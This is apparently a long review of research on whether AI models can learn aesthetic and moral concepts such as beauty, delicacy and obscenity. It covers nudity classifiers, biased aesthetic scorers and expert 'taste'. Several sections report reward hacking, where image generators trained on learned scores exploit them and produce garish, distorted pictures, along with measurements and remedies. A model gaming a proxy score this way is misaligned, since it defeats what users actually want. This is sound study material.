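Simple visual properties seem to affect people's feelings. *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes a model trained on nearly 8,000 emotionally charged photographs to predict whether a picture feels positive or negative. The model used basic visual features, such as the proportions of different colours, and did not identify objects. It predicted people's feelings about abstract paintings even better than their feelings about photographs. Its predictions for photographs matched people's feelings more closely when people saw the pictures upside down for a tenth of a second,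 too briefly to recognise much. In brain scans, the feelings the model predicted were associated almost entirely with activity in visual areas, while feelings about recognised objects involved higher brain areas.

This can be true even though the deepest layers of networks predict beauty best. Colour and composition may contribute a little to the response to every picture, while the subject contributes a lot when people can recognise it. Liking a picture also differs from feeling positive. Iigaya and colleagues give the example of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, a negative image that many people like.

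### The odd one out

Studies of everyday objects compare people and models on a much larger scale. In the usual task, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. To get a network's answer, researchers multiply the activations for two pictures unit by unit and add up the products. If a vase produces activations of (3, 1), a jug (2, 2) and a lizard (0, 3), the vase and jug score 8, the jug and lizard 6, and the vase and lizard 3. The highest score marks the vase and jug as the most similar pair, so the lizard is the odd one out.

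Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects with 20 million choices from the neural network VGG-16. They looked for a small set of qualities that would explain each side's choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. The overall patterns of similarity between objects correlated at 0.55. But raters who did not know which side a quality came from judged most of the human qualities to be about meaning, such as being an animal or food, while they judged the network's to be more often about appearance, such as being round or green, or a mix of the two.

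Even qualities that seemed to match differed. The network's closest counterpart to "animal" gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Its version of "string-like" also included things that are not string-like. People and the network often picked the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner and colleagues found these differences only by comparing the qualities one by one, because the single figure of 0.55 does not show them.

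Vision models are weakest on broad categories. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected people's choices among pictures from widely different categories. People agreed with one another 62 per cent of the time. Existing models matched the majority's choice in 36 to 57 per cent of cases, and guessing would match it in 33 per cent. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Two Gemini models that Google has since replaced did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

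The researchers then fitted a model to human choices, used it to label many new sets of three pictures, and trained the other models on those labels. Accuracy on the broad categories rose to between 66 and 69 per cent. This is higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other, because the models only had to match the majority. The retrained models were also less certain about the choices that took people longer, which was barely true before retraining. They also got better at tasks outside the study, such as recognising a category from one example. The models' similarity to people is no longer independent evidence, because Muttenthaler and colleagues trained them to be similar, but builders who want a model to generalise as people do can try this method.

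Training on language may bring models closer without any such correction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, some of which could also process pictures. From these choices, they derived 66 interpretable dimensions, which grouped objects much as people do and aligned with activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. They describe the result as similar to human concepts but "not identical".

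The features that vision models share with one another tend to be the ones they share with people. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extracted 8,100 dimensions from 162 models. The dimensions that recurred across models mostly represented kinds of object, while people could make no sense of 78 per cent of the least shared ones. Models with more of the shared dimensions were better at predicting both human choices and activity in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The advantage for human choices was modest, with the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicting 42 per cent of them and the other half 37 per cent. The unshared dimensions mattered just as much as the shared ones to how each model organised its pictures, so a model can have the human categories and still depend heavily on other dimensions.

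None of these studies asked about beauty. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity has no single definition. It changes with context, so a vase resembles a jug as a container but may resemble a lily in its delicacy. A model builder could give people and a model sets of three items, mixing vases, drawings and melodies, and ask which is the odd one out in delicacy. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, and it would be much more informative than another comparison of animals with tools.

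### Whether feeling belongs to the concept

All of these comparisons assume that a concept is a way of sorting things. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that beauty is different, because calling something beautiful rests on a pleasure that the judge feels, which must not depend on wanting to own or use the object. He thought this pleasure comes from a free play between imagination and understanding, and that because all people have these faculties, someone who finds a rose beautiful expects everyone to agree, even though no proof could make them.

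Kant held that someone who compares many such judgements and concludes that roses in general are beautiful is making a logical judgement, which is based on judgements of taste but is not one itself. NIMA's scores would be generalisations of this kind, because the network learned from the votes of people who presumably had felt something. More votes would make the scores more accurate but, on Kant's view, would never make them judgements of taste.

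There is some evidence that pleasure matters. In Brielmann and Pelli's study of the OASIS photographs, none of the people with the least capacity for pleasure gave average beauty ratings above the overall median, while about half of the other participants did. But these people may still have ranked the photographs in the same order as everyone else, with lakes above litter. If so, pleasure would affect how strongly they respond, but not whether they can tell which picture is more beautiful.

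Depression offers a similar test. Vukosav and colleagues report that people with depression rate faces as unattractive more often than other people do, but they found no such effect for landscapes. If landscapes gave people with depression less pleasure than they give others, this would be a problem for Kant, because these people would be judging beauty without the pleasure he thinks the judgement is based on. To find out, a study would have to measure pleasure and judgements of beauty separately. Everyday experience also counts somewhat against Kant, since a tired critic can recognise that a sonata is beautiful and feel nothing, though he could reply that she is relying on her memory of earlier pleasure.

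A weaker requirement leaves out pleasure but keeps experience. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called it the acquaintance principle: a judgement of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience, and people can rarely pass it on to others. This explains why "It's a beautiful film, but I haven't seen it" sounds odd. However, people do seem to learn about beauty from others. None of the ancient painter Zeuxis's work survives, but it is reasonable to believe that his paintings were beautiful because people who saw them said so. The philosopher Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations of the oddness. Perhaps testimony cannot give anyone knowledge of beauty, or perhaps it can, but a social rule forbids people to judge on that basis. If the second explanation is right, a machine that has experienced nothing could still know from testimony which films are beautiful.

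The principle also needs an account of what counts as experience. A program that scores a photograph from its caption clearly has no acquaintance with the photograph. A network that processes every pixel has had contact with it in one sense, but whether that contact counts as experience is disputed.

### Bodies and societies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people recognise what matters in a situation through their bodies. A chair is something to sit on partly because human knees bend the way they do. He mainly criticised programs that followed written rules, and he was more hopeful about neural networks. But in the 1992 edition he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had their needs and emotions and a body much like theirs.

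Dreyfus's argument is partly an empirical prediction, and the evidence since then is mixed. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models trained only on text form a structure of concepts that predicts human judgements and aligns with human brain activity, which is much more than his argument would suggest. But language models' ratings of words differ most from people's on qualities that involve movement, and models also trained on pictures come closer on visual qualities. Delicacy may be a hard case, because part of what people know about a delicate vase is how carefully to hold it.

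Human concepts involve the body in some way. In *Indirect experiential grounding*, people's brain activity reflected the similarities between abstract scientific concepts, and 47.8 per cent of the voxels that reflected them were also active in a task involving movement. But such activity may accompany a concept without being needed to apply it. For example, people may picture an apple when they hear the word, but they would understand the word without the picture.

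The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Dreyfus gave too much weight to the body and too little to society. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he uses the example of riding a bicycle. Balancing is hard to describe, but a machine can do it because it is a matter of mechanics. Riding in traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect, which varies by city and changes over time. Collins holds that people acquire this knowledge only by living in a society, and that nobody knows how to give it to a machine. He considers having a body like other people's less important. He learned the language of gravitational-wave physics by talking to physicists for years, and in a test, specialists could not reliably tell his written answers from a physicist's.

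Obscenity fits Collins's account better than beauty does, because the American test refers to the standards of a community at a particular time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* gives a small example of what one can miss by looking at pictures. Vision networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects, which belong together because of what people do with them.

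Language models make Collins's argument harder to assess. They have learned from an enormous amount of conversation, which is also how Collins learned his physics, and they can look up recent news. But a model with fixed weights does not take part in the conversation as a resident does. When a resident misjudges what a town finds offensive, neighbours react and the resident adjusts, and over the years residents also change the standard. A builder can imitate some of this by regularly collecting new verdicts and retraining the model. If such a model kept up with a shifting standard as well as newcomers to the town do, little would remain of Collins's objection about verdicts.

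### Predicting a response and having one

The best evidence that feeling is dispensable is the success of networks that, as far as anybody knows, feel nothing. Edward Vessel, who worked with Conwell on probing vision models, said of the models' training that "Nothing about this task is emotional or affective" (The RICC, *Exploring emotion through visual perception*). If such networks can supply what a predictor needs, perception probably carries most of the information behind people's average ratings.

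Averaging ratings across people removes much of what hunger, love or a bad mood contributes to one person's ratings before anyone tests whether a model can do without it. These effects would remain in individual ratings, which models predict much less accurately. Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023) note that image features leave a large fraction of the variance in ratings of artworks unexplained.

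The preferences in a probe also come from the ratings of people who could feel. A chemist can learn to predict whether milk will smell sour from its molecules, but only after somebody has smelled many samples. The chemist's success would show that the molecules determine the smell, but not that the chemist can smell anything or that the concept of sourness would exist if nobody could smell. Similarly, a model's success in predicting beauty would not show that the model feels anything, or that the concept of beauty would exist if nobody could feel.

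A functionalist would reply that this comparison assumes too much. Functionalism defines a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature withdraw, complain and avoid the same thing in future. On this view, a machine with a state that played the role of pleasure in a vase would have that pleasure, whatever the machine was made of.

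The functionalist reply makes the argument about feeling partly testable. If a state made a model choose the delicate vase when nobody had asked for a rating, and give up something else to get it, that would be evidence that the state plays the role of a feeling. The evidence would be stronger if the state lasted, but the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not seem to last.

If removing the state changed only what the model wrote about beauty, that would be evidence against the state playing this role. A more revealing test would use two groups with opposed tastes, such as people who prefer abstract paintings and people who prefer figurative ones. A researcher could ask the model to predict each group's ratings in turn, then let it choose a painting for a task of its own. If the state follows whichever group the researcher has named and doesn't influence the model's own choice, it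 is a forecast of other people's pleasure. People can make such forecasts too, but their own preferences stay the same while they do.

A model that passed every test would still not convince everyone. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China, connected by radio, passing signals to one another exactly as the cells of a brain do. Although the system would function like a brain, he found it hard to believe that it would feel anything. Functionalists answer that intuitions about such a strange case are worth little, and neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter. The tests are still useful to people building models, because a model that uses its sense of delicacy only when rating work will produce clumsy work whenever it isn't asked for a rating.

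## Testing the learned concept on unfamiliar cases and as a target

A trained model, like the thickness gauge for wine glasses, may match people's judgments by relying on the wrong cue, and nobody knows in advance which cue that is. The builder has to look for cases where the model's classification would differ from people's. For a pornography detector, an obvious case to test is the artistic nude, which shows as much skin as pornography but which most people classify differently.

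### Three classifiers and the artistic nude

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three public classifiers on such pictures: Yahoo's, NudeNet, and Private Detector, which comes from the dating app Bumble. NudeNet's developers trained it first on 160,000 pictures that Yahoo's classifier had apparently labelled, and then on their own collection.

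Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the removal of art from social media, supplied 143 contemporary works that platforms had taken down between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, and 3,043 recent pictures from pornographic forums on Reddit. The table shows the share of each collection that the classifiers flagged as unsafe.

| | NudeNet | Yahoo's classifier | Private Detector |
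|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks removed by platforms | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector raised the fewest false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It flags nudity less often in general, and is no better at telling art from pornography.

All of this rests on the doubtful assumption that every artwork is safe, so that every flag on one is a mistake. Some artists deliberately work on the border of pornography, as Riccio and colleagues acknowledge, and the researchers did not ask any viewers to judge the works. A platform may also ban most photographed nudity, and a classifier that flags a fine photograph of a nude would then be applying the platform's rule correctly. American obscenity law exempts works of serious artistic value, but not everything an artist makes has such value.

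The premise matters more for some classifiers than for others. If a fifth of the 143 works really were unsafe and each classifier flagged all of those, Yahoo's classifier would still be wrong about roughly 35 per cent of the remaining works, but Private Detector would be wrong about only 2 per cent. The three classifiers gave the same verdict on only 60 of the 143 works, so at least one of them was wrong on each of the other 83, whichever works were really unsafe.

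The 143 works are also not a fair sample of contemporary art, because platforms had already removed all of them. False alarms are probably rarer for contemporary nudes in general.

On WikiArt, NudeNet flagged 8.3 per cent of female nudes and 5.5 per cent of male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 per cent. Yahoo's classifier flagged female and male nudes at about the same rate but flagged older works much more often. Among female nudes, it flagged 50.8 per cent of those from before 1800 and 20.6 per cent of those from 2000 onwards. Style may explain part of this, because older painters mostly tried to paint lifelike bodies. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 nudes by Zinaida Serebriakova, a realist, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, who stretched and simplified his figures.

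Riccio and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography. All three were right more than 95 per cent of the time on new pictures from those two sources. On the removed artworks, they accepted only 58 to 64 per cent, and Private Detector fell from 78.5 to 57.9 per cent. About two-thirds of the removed works are photographs or look like photographs. The classifiers had probably learned to separate paintings from photographs, which works well when all the art comes from WikiArt and all the photographs come from Reddit. Testing only on held-out pictures from those two sources would not have revealed the problem.

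The researchers tried to fix this by adding text, using CLIP. They compared each picture with ten phrases, five such as "Fine Art Nudity" and five such as "Obscene Nudity", and classified it by the nearest phrases. CLIP accepted 84.7 per cent of the removed artworks and 97.9 per cent of the WikiArt nudes. However, it caught only 82.8 per cent of the pornography, so some of the improvement again came from accepting more pictures of both kinds. Averaging the shares of art and pornography that each system classified correctly gives CLIP 84 per cent on the removed works against NudeNet's 81, and 90 per cent on WikiArt against NudeNet's 94. The pornography that CLIP missed mostly showed women in refined poses and careful lighting, so CLIP may have been responding partly to how polished a picture looked.

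### What newer models do near the boundary

Vision-language models can take a written policy and a post's text along with its picture. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which labels pornography separately from non-sexual nudity. To include hard cases, they chose 1,000 of the posts from those that Bluesky had not labelled but that most resembled posts it had. Human annotators judged 34.6 per cent of these unsafe. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 87 per cent of the unsafe posts, and 80 per cent of the posts it flagged were unsafe.

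When given only the labels and their short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with earlier decisions as examples, while Bluesky's own system had 0.22. These figures are imprecise because only 27 of the random posts were unsafe.

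The totals also cover threats, insults and gore, so they don't show how well the models judge artistic nudes. They do show that the boundary for adult content is still unsettled. Qwen 3.5, an open model, often labelled material as pornography when another open model, Gemma 4, labelled it as merely sexual or as figurative. When the two disagreed, they tended to cite different rules.

Bao and colleagues give examples of further failures by slightly older models. One model described a scene without mentioning its harmful detail, another misread what a picture implied, and a third refused to answer yes or no. Testers can easily overlook refusals, and if they drop them from the count, a model that refuses the hardest pictures will look the most accurate.

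### The same picture elsewhere, and pictures from elsewhere

A case can also become unfamiliar because its context changes, and a classifier that receives only pixels cannot detect that change. The best evidence on context concerns scorers of generated pictures, which receive the user's request as well as the picture. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) took 300 plain captions and had a model rewrite each one to ask for qualities people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made a picture from each version, and the scorers had to pick the picture that better fitted the rewritten request. HPSv3, which learned from people's choices between pictures, was right only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. BLIP, which learned only to match pictures with text, was right 97 per cent of the time. However, the right answer was nearly always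 the uglier picture, so a scorer that always chose the uglier picture would have done as well as BLIP.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the request was for an angry face, HPSv3 gave the angry face the higher score only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for BLIP. HPSv3 had evidently learned that people prefer cheerful pictures, and it favoured them even when the user wanted the opposite.

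*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* provides the largest test of differences between cultures. It examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training pictures for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The median score was 5.73 for European paintings, 4.56 for Islamic art, and 4.29 for Greek and Roman art. None of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

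The researchers link this to the people who supplied the predictor's training scores, mainly English-speaking photographers and Western enthusiasts of AI art. That is plausible, but the museum's departments also hold different kinds of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, so much of the gap may reflect the difference between paintings and photographs of objects. In addition, a low score is an error only if people would rate the work higher, and the audit compares the scores only with one another, not with ratings from the cultures concerned.

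The effect of style is clearer because it appears even when only paintings are compared. On WikiArt, the same predictor gave a median score of 7.09 to paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, compared with 5.51 for Picasso and 5.17 for Dalí. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Guo and colleagues found something similar with HPSv3, which gave about 10,000 real paintings an average of 5.86 and Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive generated pictures can score 10 to 15. Again, nobody established that viewers would prefer the generated pictures to the paintings, and few curators would accept the ranking.

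The things people judge and the standards they use both change over time. Image generators improve quickly, and HPSv3 learned largely from the output of older ones. *HPSv3++* (2026), which describes an updated version, measured how widely the scores varied among several pictures made for the same request. The standard deviation was 3.53 for a generator that HPSv3 had trained on and 2.79 for a newer one. After further training on the newer generator's pictures, the standard deviation for that generator doubled to 5.63, while the one for the older generator hardly changed. A narrow spread of scores is therefore an easily measured warning that a scorer can't judge a generator's pictures well, though pictures from a better generator may also just differ less in quality.

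To measure how fast a fixed model's standards of obscenity go out of date, researchers would have to collect verdicts on the same films several years apart.

### Building a test set

A useful test set can be quite small if its cases are well chosen:

1. Write down the cues that usually accompany the concept in the training data, such as bare skin or a photographic look. Collect cases that have the cue without the concept, and others that have the concept without the cue.
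2. Make pairs that differ in one respect, such as the same picture with two captions or the same face with two expressions.
3. Add cases on which existing models disagree, since at least one model must be wrong about each.
4. Show every case in its context to several people from the group whose judgement the model should copy, and keep all their verdicts.
5. Count errors in both directions, separately for each kind of case, and report them beside the rate at which people agreed. If a model errs on 20 of 100 cases of one kind, its true error rate is probably between 12 and 28 per cent.
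6. Keep the set out of training, and replace old cases from time to time.

The fourth step is the easiest to spoil. *HPSv3++* discarded a human choice whenever two models both disagreed with it, which removed about 29 per cent of the choices about beauty. Many of these were presumably careless answers, but the procedure also removes cases where people and models really differ, and a tester needs those most.

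People can also construct inputs that mislead a classifier, sometimes with changes a viewer would hardly notice. Testing the classifier on naturally occurring cases gives little idea of how well it will perform on such inputs.

### When the score becomes the goal

Overrated pictures matter more when a learned score is used to train a generator or to pick the best of many drafts. Even if the scorer overrates only a few strange pictures, optimisation tends to find them, because the most overrated pictures are among those with the highest scores. Over-optimisation means pushing a learned score so high that true quality, as people judge it, stops rising or starts to fall.

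The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and measured how the large model's scores changed.

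They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new model had moved from the original one. For each answer the new model gives, take the natural logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The average of these logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, if the old model gave two answers equally often and the new one always gives the first, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. Let d be the square root of the divergence. When the optimiser simply picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, the true score follows

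R = d(a − bd),

where R is the gain over the original model, a reflects how useful the learned score is at first, and b reflects how quickly it misleads. The curve rises, peaks at d = a / 2b and then falls.

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. At d = 5 the whole gain has gone. For this method the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert d into a number of drafts:

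| Drafts | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these invented values, sixteen drafts give about four-fifths of the possible gain, and reaching d = 5 would take nearly 200 billion. Picking the best of a few drafts is a fairly safe use of an imperfect score. The shape of the curve itself is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose it from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts and then found that it also held for up to 60,000.

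Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, R = d(a − b ln d), with its own values of a and b. It moves the model much further for the same improvement, so the two methods' divergences are not comparable. Scorers trained on more comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from the original had about the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers suspected this depends on their settings. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the logarithmic curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

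Random error in the score would not be enough to make quality fall. Suppose that the score is true quality plus an independent error, that both follow a bell curve, and that both average zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

s × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. This is disappointing, but a higher score still means a better answer. For quality to fall, the errors have to be larger or more lopsided among the answers that optimisation reaches, as they would be if a scorer overrated bright colours and the generator kept making them brighter.

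More human judgements let a builder optimise further, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with language models and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. If we ignore p, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 22 per cent. A large reward model again took the place of people, so neither study shows exactly where human readers would notice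 the decline.

### Glossy pictures with too many limbs

The effects of training a model to score highly are easy to see in image generators. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator called Janus-Pro to score highly on HPS, a forerunner of HPSv3. Its pictures became vivid, then over-saturated and unrealistic. When trained with other scorers, which checked whether the requested objects were present, it produced plain pictures centred on those objects. With every scorer, it also produced duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and bodies that merged into one another.

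The scorers barely penalized these faults. The researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, with one structurally sound picture and one faulty one in each pair. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 108 pairs, barely more than the 101 expected by chance, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in only 84. The researchers then built another scorer by refining the instructions to a vision-language model on about 200 examples, and it scored the sound picture higher in 161 pairs.

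Adding this scorer to the training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on a separate test and lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. The untrained generator's aesthetic rating was 0.38, so most of the gain remained, and part of the drop may have come from losing the garish colours.

The damage can occur without retraining a generator. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adjusted only the random noise from which a generator starts a picture, to raise a learned aesthetic score. As that score rose, the pictures' ratings from two scorers not used in the optimisation fell steadily. Forcing the adjusted noise to keep the statistics of ordinary random noise prevented the decline.

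A score can also reflect unwanted preferences along with the intended one. PickScore was trained on the choices of people who typed whatever requests they liked. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that training a generator on PickScore may make it produce more unsuitable pictures, even for innocent requests.

### Why the pictures come out alike

Optimised generators also lose variety, and this can happen even if the score contains no errors. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a standard formula for where training ends up when it maximises a score with a penalty for departing from the original model:

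new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Imagine two styles that a generator first uses equally often, and suppose that 55 per cent of people prefer the first. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between their scores. If β is 0.05, the first style becomes exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55, times as common as the second. A style that a bare majority prefers would then make up 98 per cent of the output. The scorer would have measured average taste perfectly, and 45 per cent of people would almost never get the style they like.

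Real scorers also have biases, which make the problem worse. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show generators that produce similar faces, layouts and glossy finishes for very different requests. In one example, a request for minimalism produced an oily, overworked picture that still got a high score. Their test measures whether pictures vary with the requests, using 3,200 requests that name particular identities, styles, layouts and tones. To reduce this sameness, they learn a correction to the scorer's representation of the request and train the generator on the corrected score.

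Guo and colleagues measured how this affects what users can get. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev with extra training on preference scores. The rewritten captions asked it for unattractive qualities, and only about 36 per cent of the time did the resulting picture fit those qualities better than its ordinary picture did. On a scale from 0 to 1, its angry faces scored 0.27 for anger, against 0.51 for Flux Dev, and its happy faces scored 0.61 for happiness, against 0.50.

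Pleasing most people is a reasonable default when the user has expressed no preference, but these users' requests were explicit. Google's Nano Banana made attractive pictures by default and also followed the awkward requests, so a model can do both. HPSv3's training data may be part of the problem. Its makers trained it only on pairs where they were at least 95 per cent confident that annotators agreed, which leaves out most of the pictures that divide people.

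### Remedies and how well they work

The most direct way to reduce sameness is to reward variety. DiverseGRPO, one of the methods in the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), groups the pictures made for a request by similarity and adds a bonus of λ/|C| to each picture's score, where |C| is the size of its group and λ sets the strength of the bonus. If six of eight pictures look alike and the other two are each unique, the six get λ/6 each and the other two get λ each. The method raised a measure of variety by 13 to 18 per cent at the same quality.

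He and colleagues combine such a bonus with a selective penalty in a method called GARDO. The penalty applies to only about a tenth of the pictures, those that score much better on the target than on two other scorers. From time to time, the method also replaces the original model with the current one as the reference. They trained generators to draw the right objects or legible text, which are easier to check than beauty, but the side effects were similar. The table gives the results for drawing objects.

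| | Objects as requested | HPSv3 score | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Trained without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Trained with a penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Trained with GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO kept the whole gain on the target and increased variety, but with a slightly lower HPSv3 score. HPSv3 was not used in training, so it is a fairer check than the two scorers GARDO uses to decide which pictures to restrain, although the researchers also report those two among their unseen measures.

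Still, HPSv3 is a learned scorer with known blind spots, and a remedy that does well on several learned scorers may still produce pictures that people don't like. *HPSv3++* is one of the few of these studies in which people directly compared the finished pictures. It retrained the scorer on newer pictures and on output from several stages of optimisation, then used the old and new scorers to train two copies of the same generator. Twelve people compared the results for 100 requests and preferred the copy trained with the updated scorer 77.5 per cent of the time.

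Anyone who optimises against a learned score can run a smaller version of that comparison during training. Periodically, people choose between the current model's output and an earlier version's without knowing which is which, and the builder stops training when the current model no longer wins. The builder cannot use the learned score to decide when to stop, because it may well still be rising at that point.

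## Judging writing, design and research

Most readers would let an experienced editor overrule them about a manuscript, and a laboratory may spend a year on one experiment because a senior scientist thought it was the promising one. People call this kind of judgment "taste". It is as tacit as a sense of delicacy, but it belongs to experts, and later events sometimes show whether they were right.

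Researchers can therefore score a model's taste either by how often it picks what experts pick or by whether its picks turn out well.

### Agreement and results

Expert opinion of research ideas can differ widely from how the ideas turn out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes a blind comparison in which expert researchers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The model's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in language processing which of two research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. The specialists were right 48.9 per cent of the time, so a model that copied their judgement perfectly would have done no better than chance. A language model trained on the outcomes of earlier ideas was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

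Low agreement with experts is still usually a bad sign. Suppose an expert picks the better of two proposals with probability p and a model does so with probability q. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they agree is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

An expert who is right 70 per cent of the time (p = 0.7) and a model that is right 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8) would agree 62 per cent of the time. Two experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree only 58 per cent of the time, so the more accurate model agrees with an expert more often than another expert does. This calculation no longer holds when experts share mistakes, perhaps because they all learned the field from the same few people. A model that avoids a shared mistake then scores lower because it disagrees with them.

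### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

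At first the researchers hardly agreed, with one researcher's preference matching a colleague's 53 per cent of the time. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. But among judgements that researchers reported making with "strong" confidence, agreement was 59 per cent before discussion and 68 per cent after. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only strong judgements made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

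The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time. None of the other 18 did clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41 per cent.

Ninety-two pairs cannot show very much. For a share p measured on n pairs, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Fable 5's score of 60 per cent on 92 pairs has a margin of error of 10 points, so its true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. The human score is based on 85 pairs and has a margin of 9 points. The 17-point gap between them has a margin of about 13 points, so it is probably real but could be quite small. The true margins are wider than these, because the pairs draw on just 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. Reducing the margin on a score of 60 per cent to 5 points would take about 370 independent pairs.

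Fable 5's 60 per cent was also the highest of many scores, so it could be partly luck. If 19 judges had preferences unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, the best of them would have close to an even chance of reaching 60 per cent. Luck less easily explains Fable 5's improvement from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, although the pairs were the same each time. By the same arithmetic, a score below chance means little unless it is under about 40 per cent.

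The comparison with people also needs care, because the 77 per cent figure covers cases that one researcher found clearly different after discussing them, and the models had no such discussion. On an ordinary pair, rated alone, these researchers would have predicted a colleague's preference barely better than chance. The models would presumably do no better on such pairs, but that would not show that people are better at the task.

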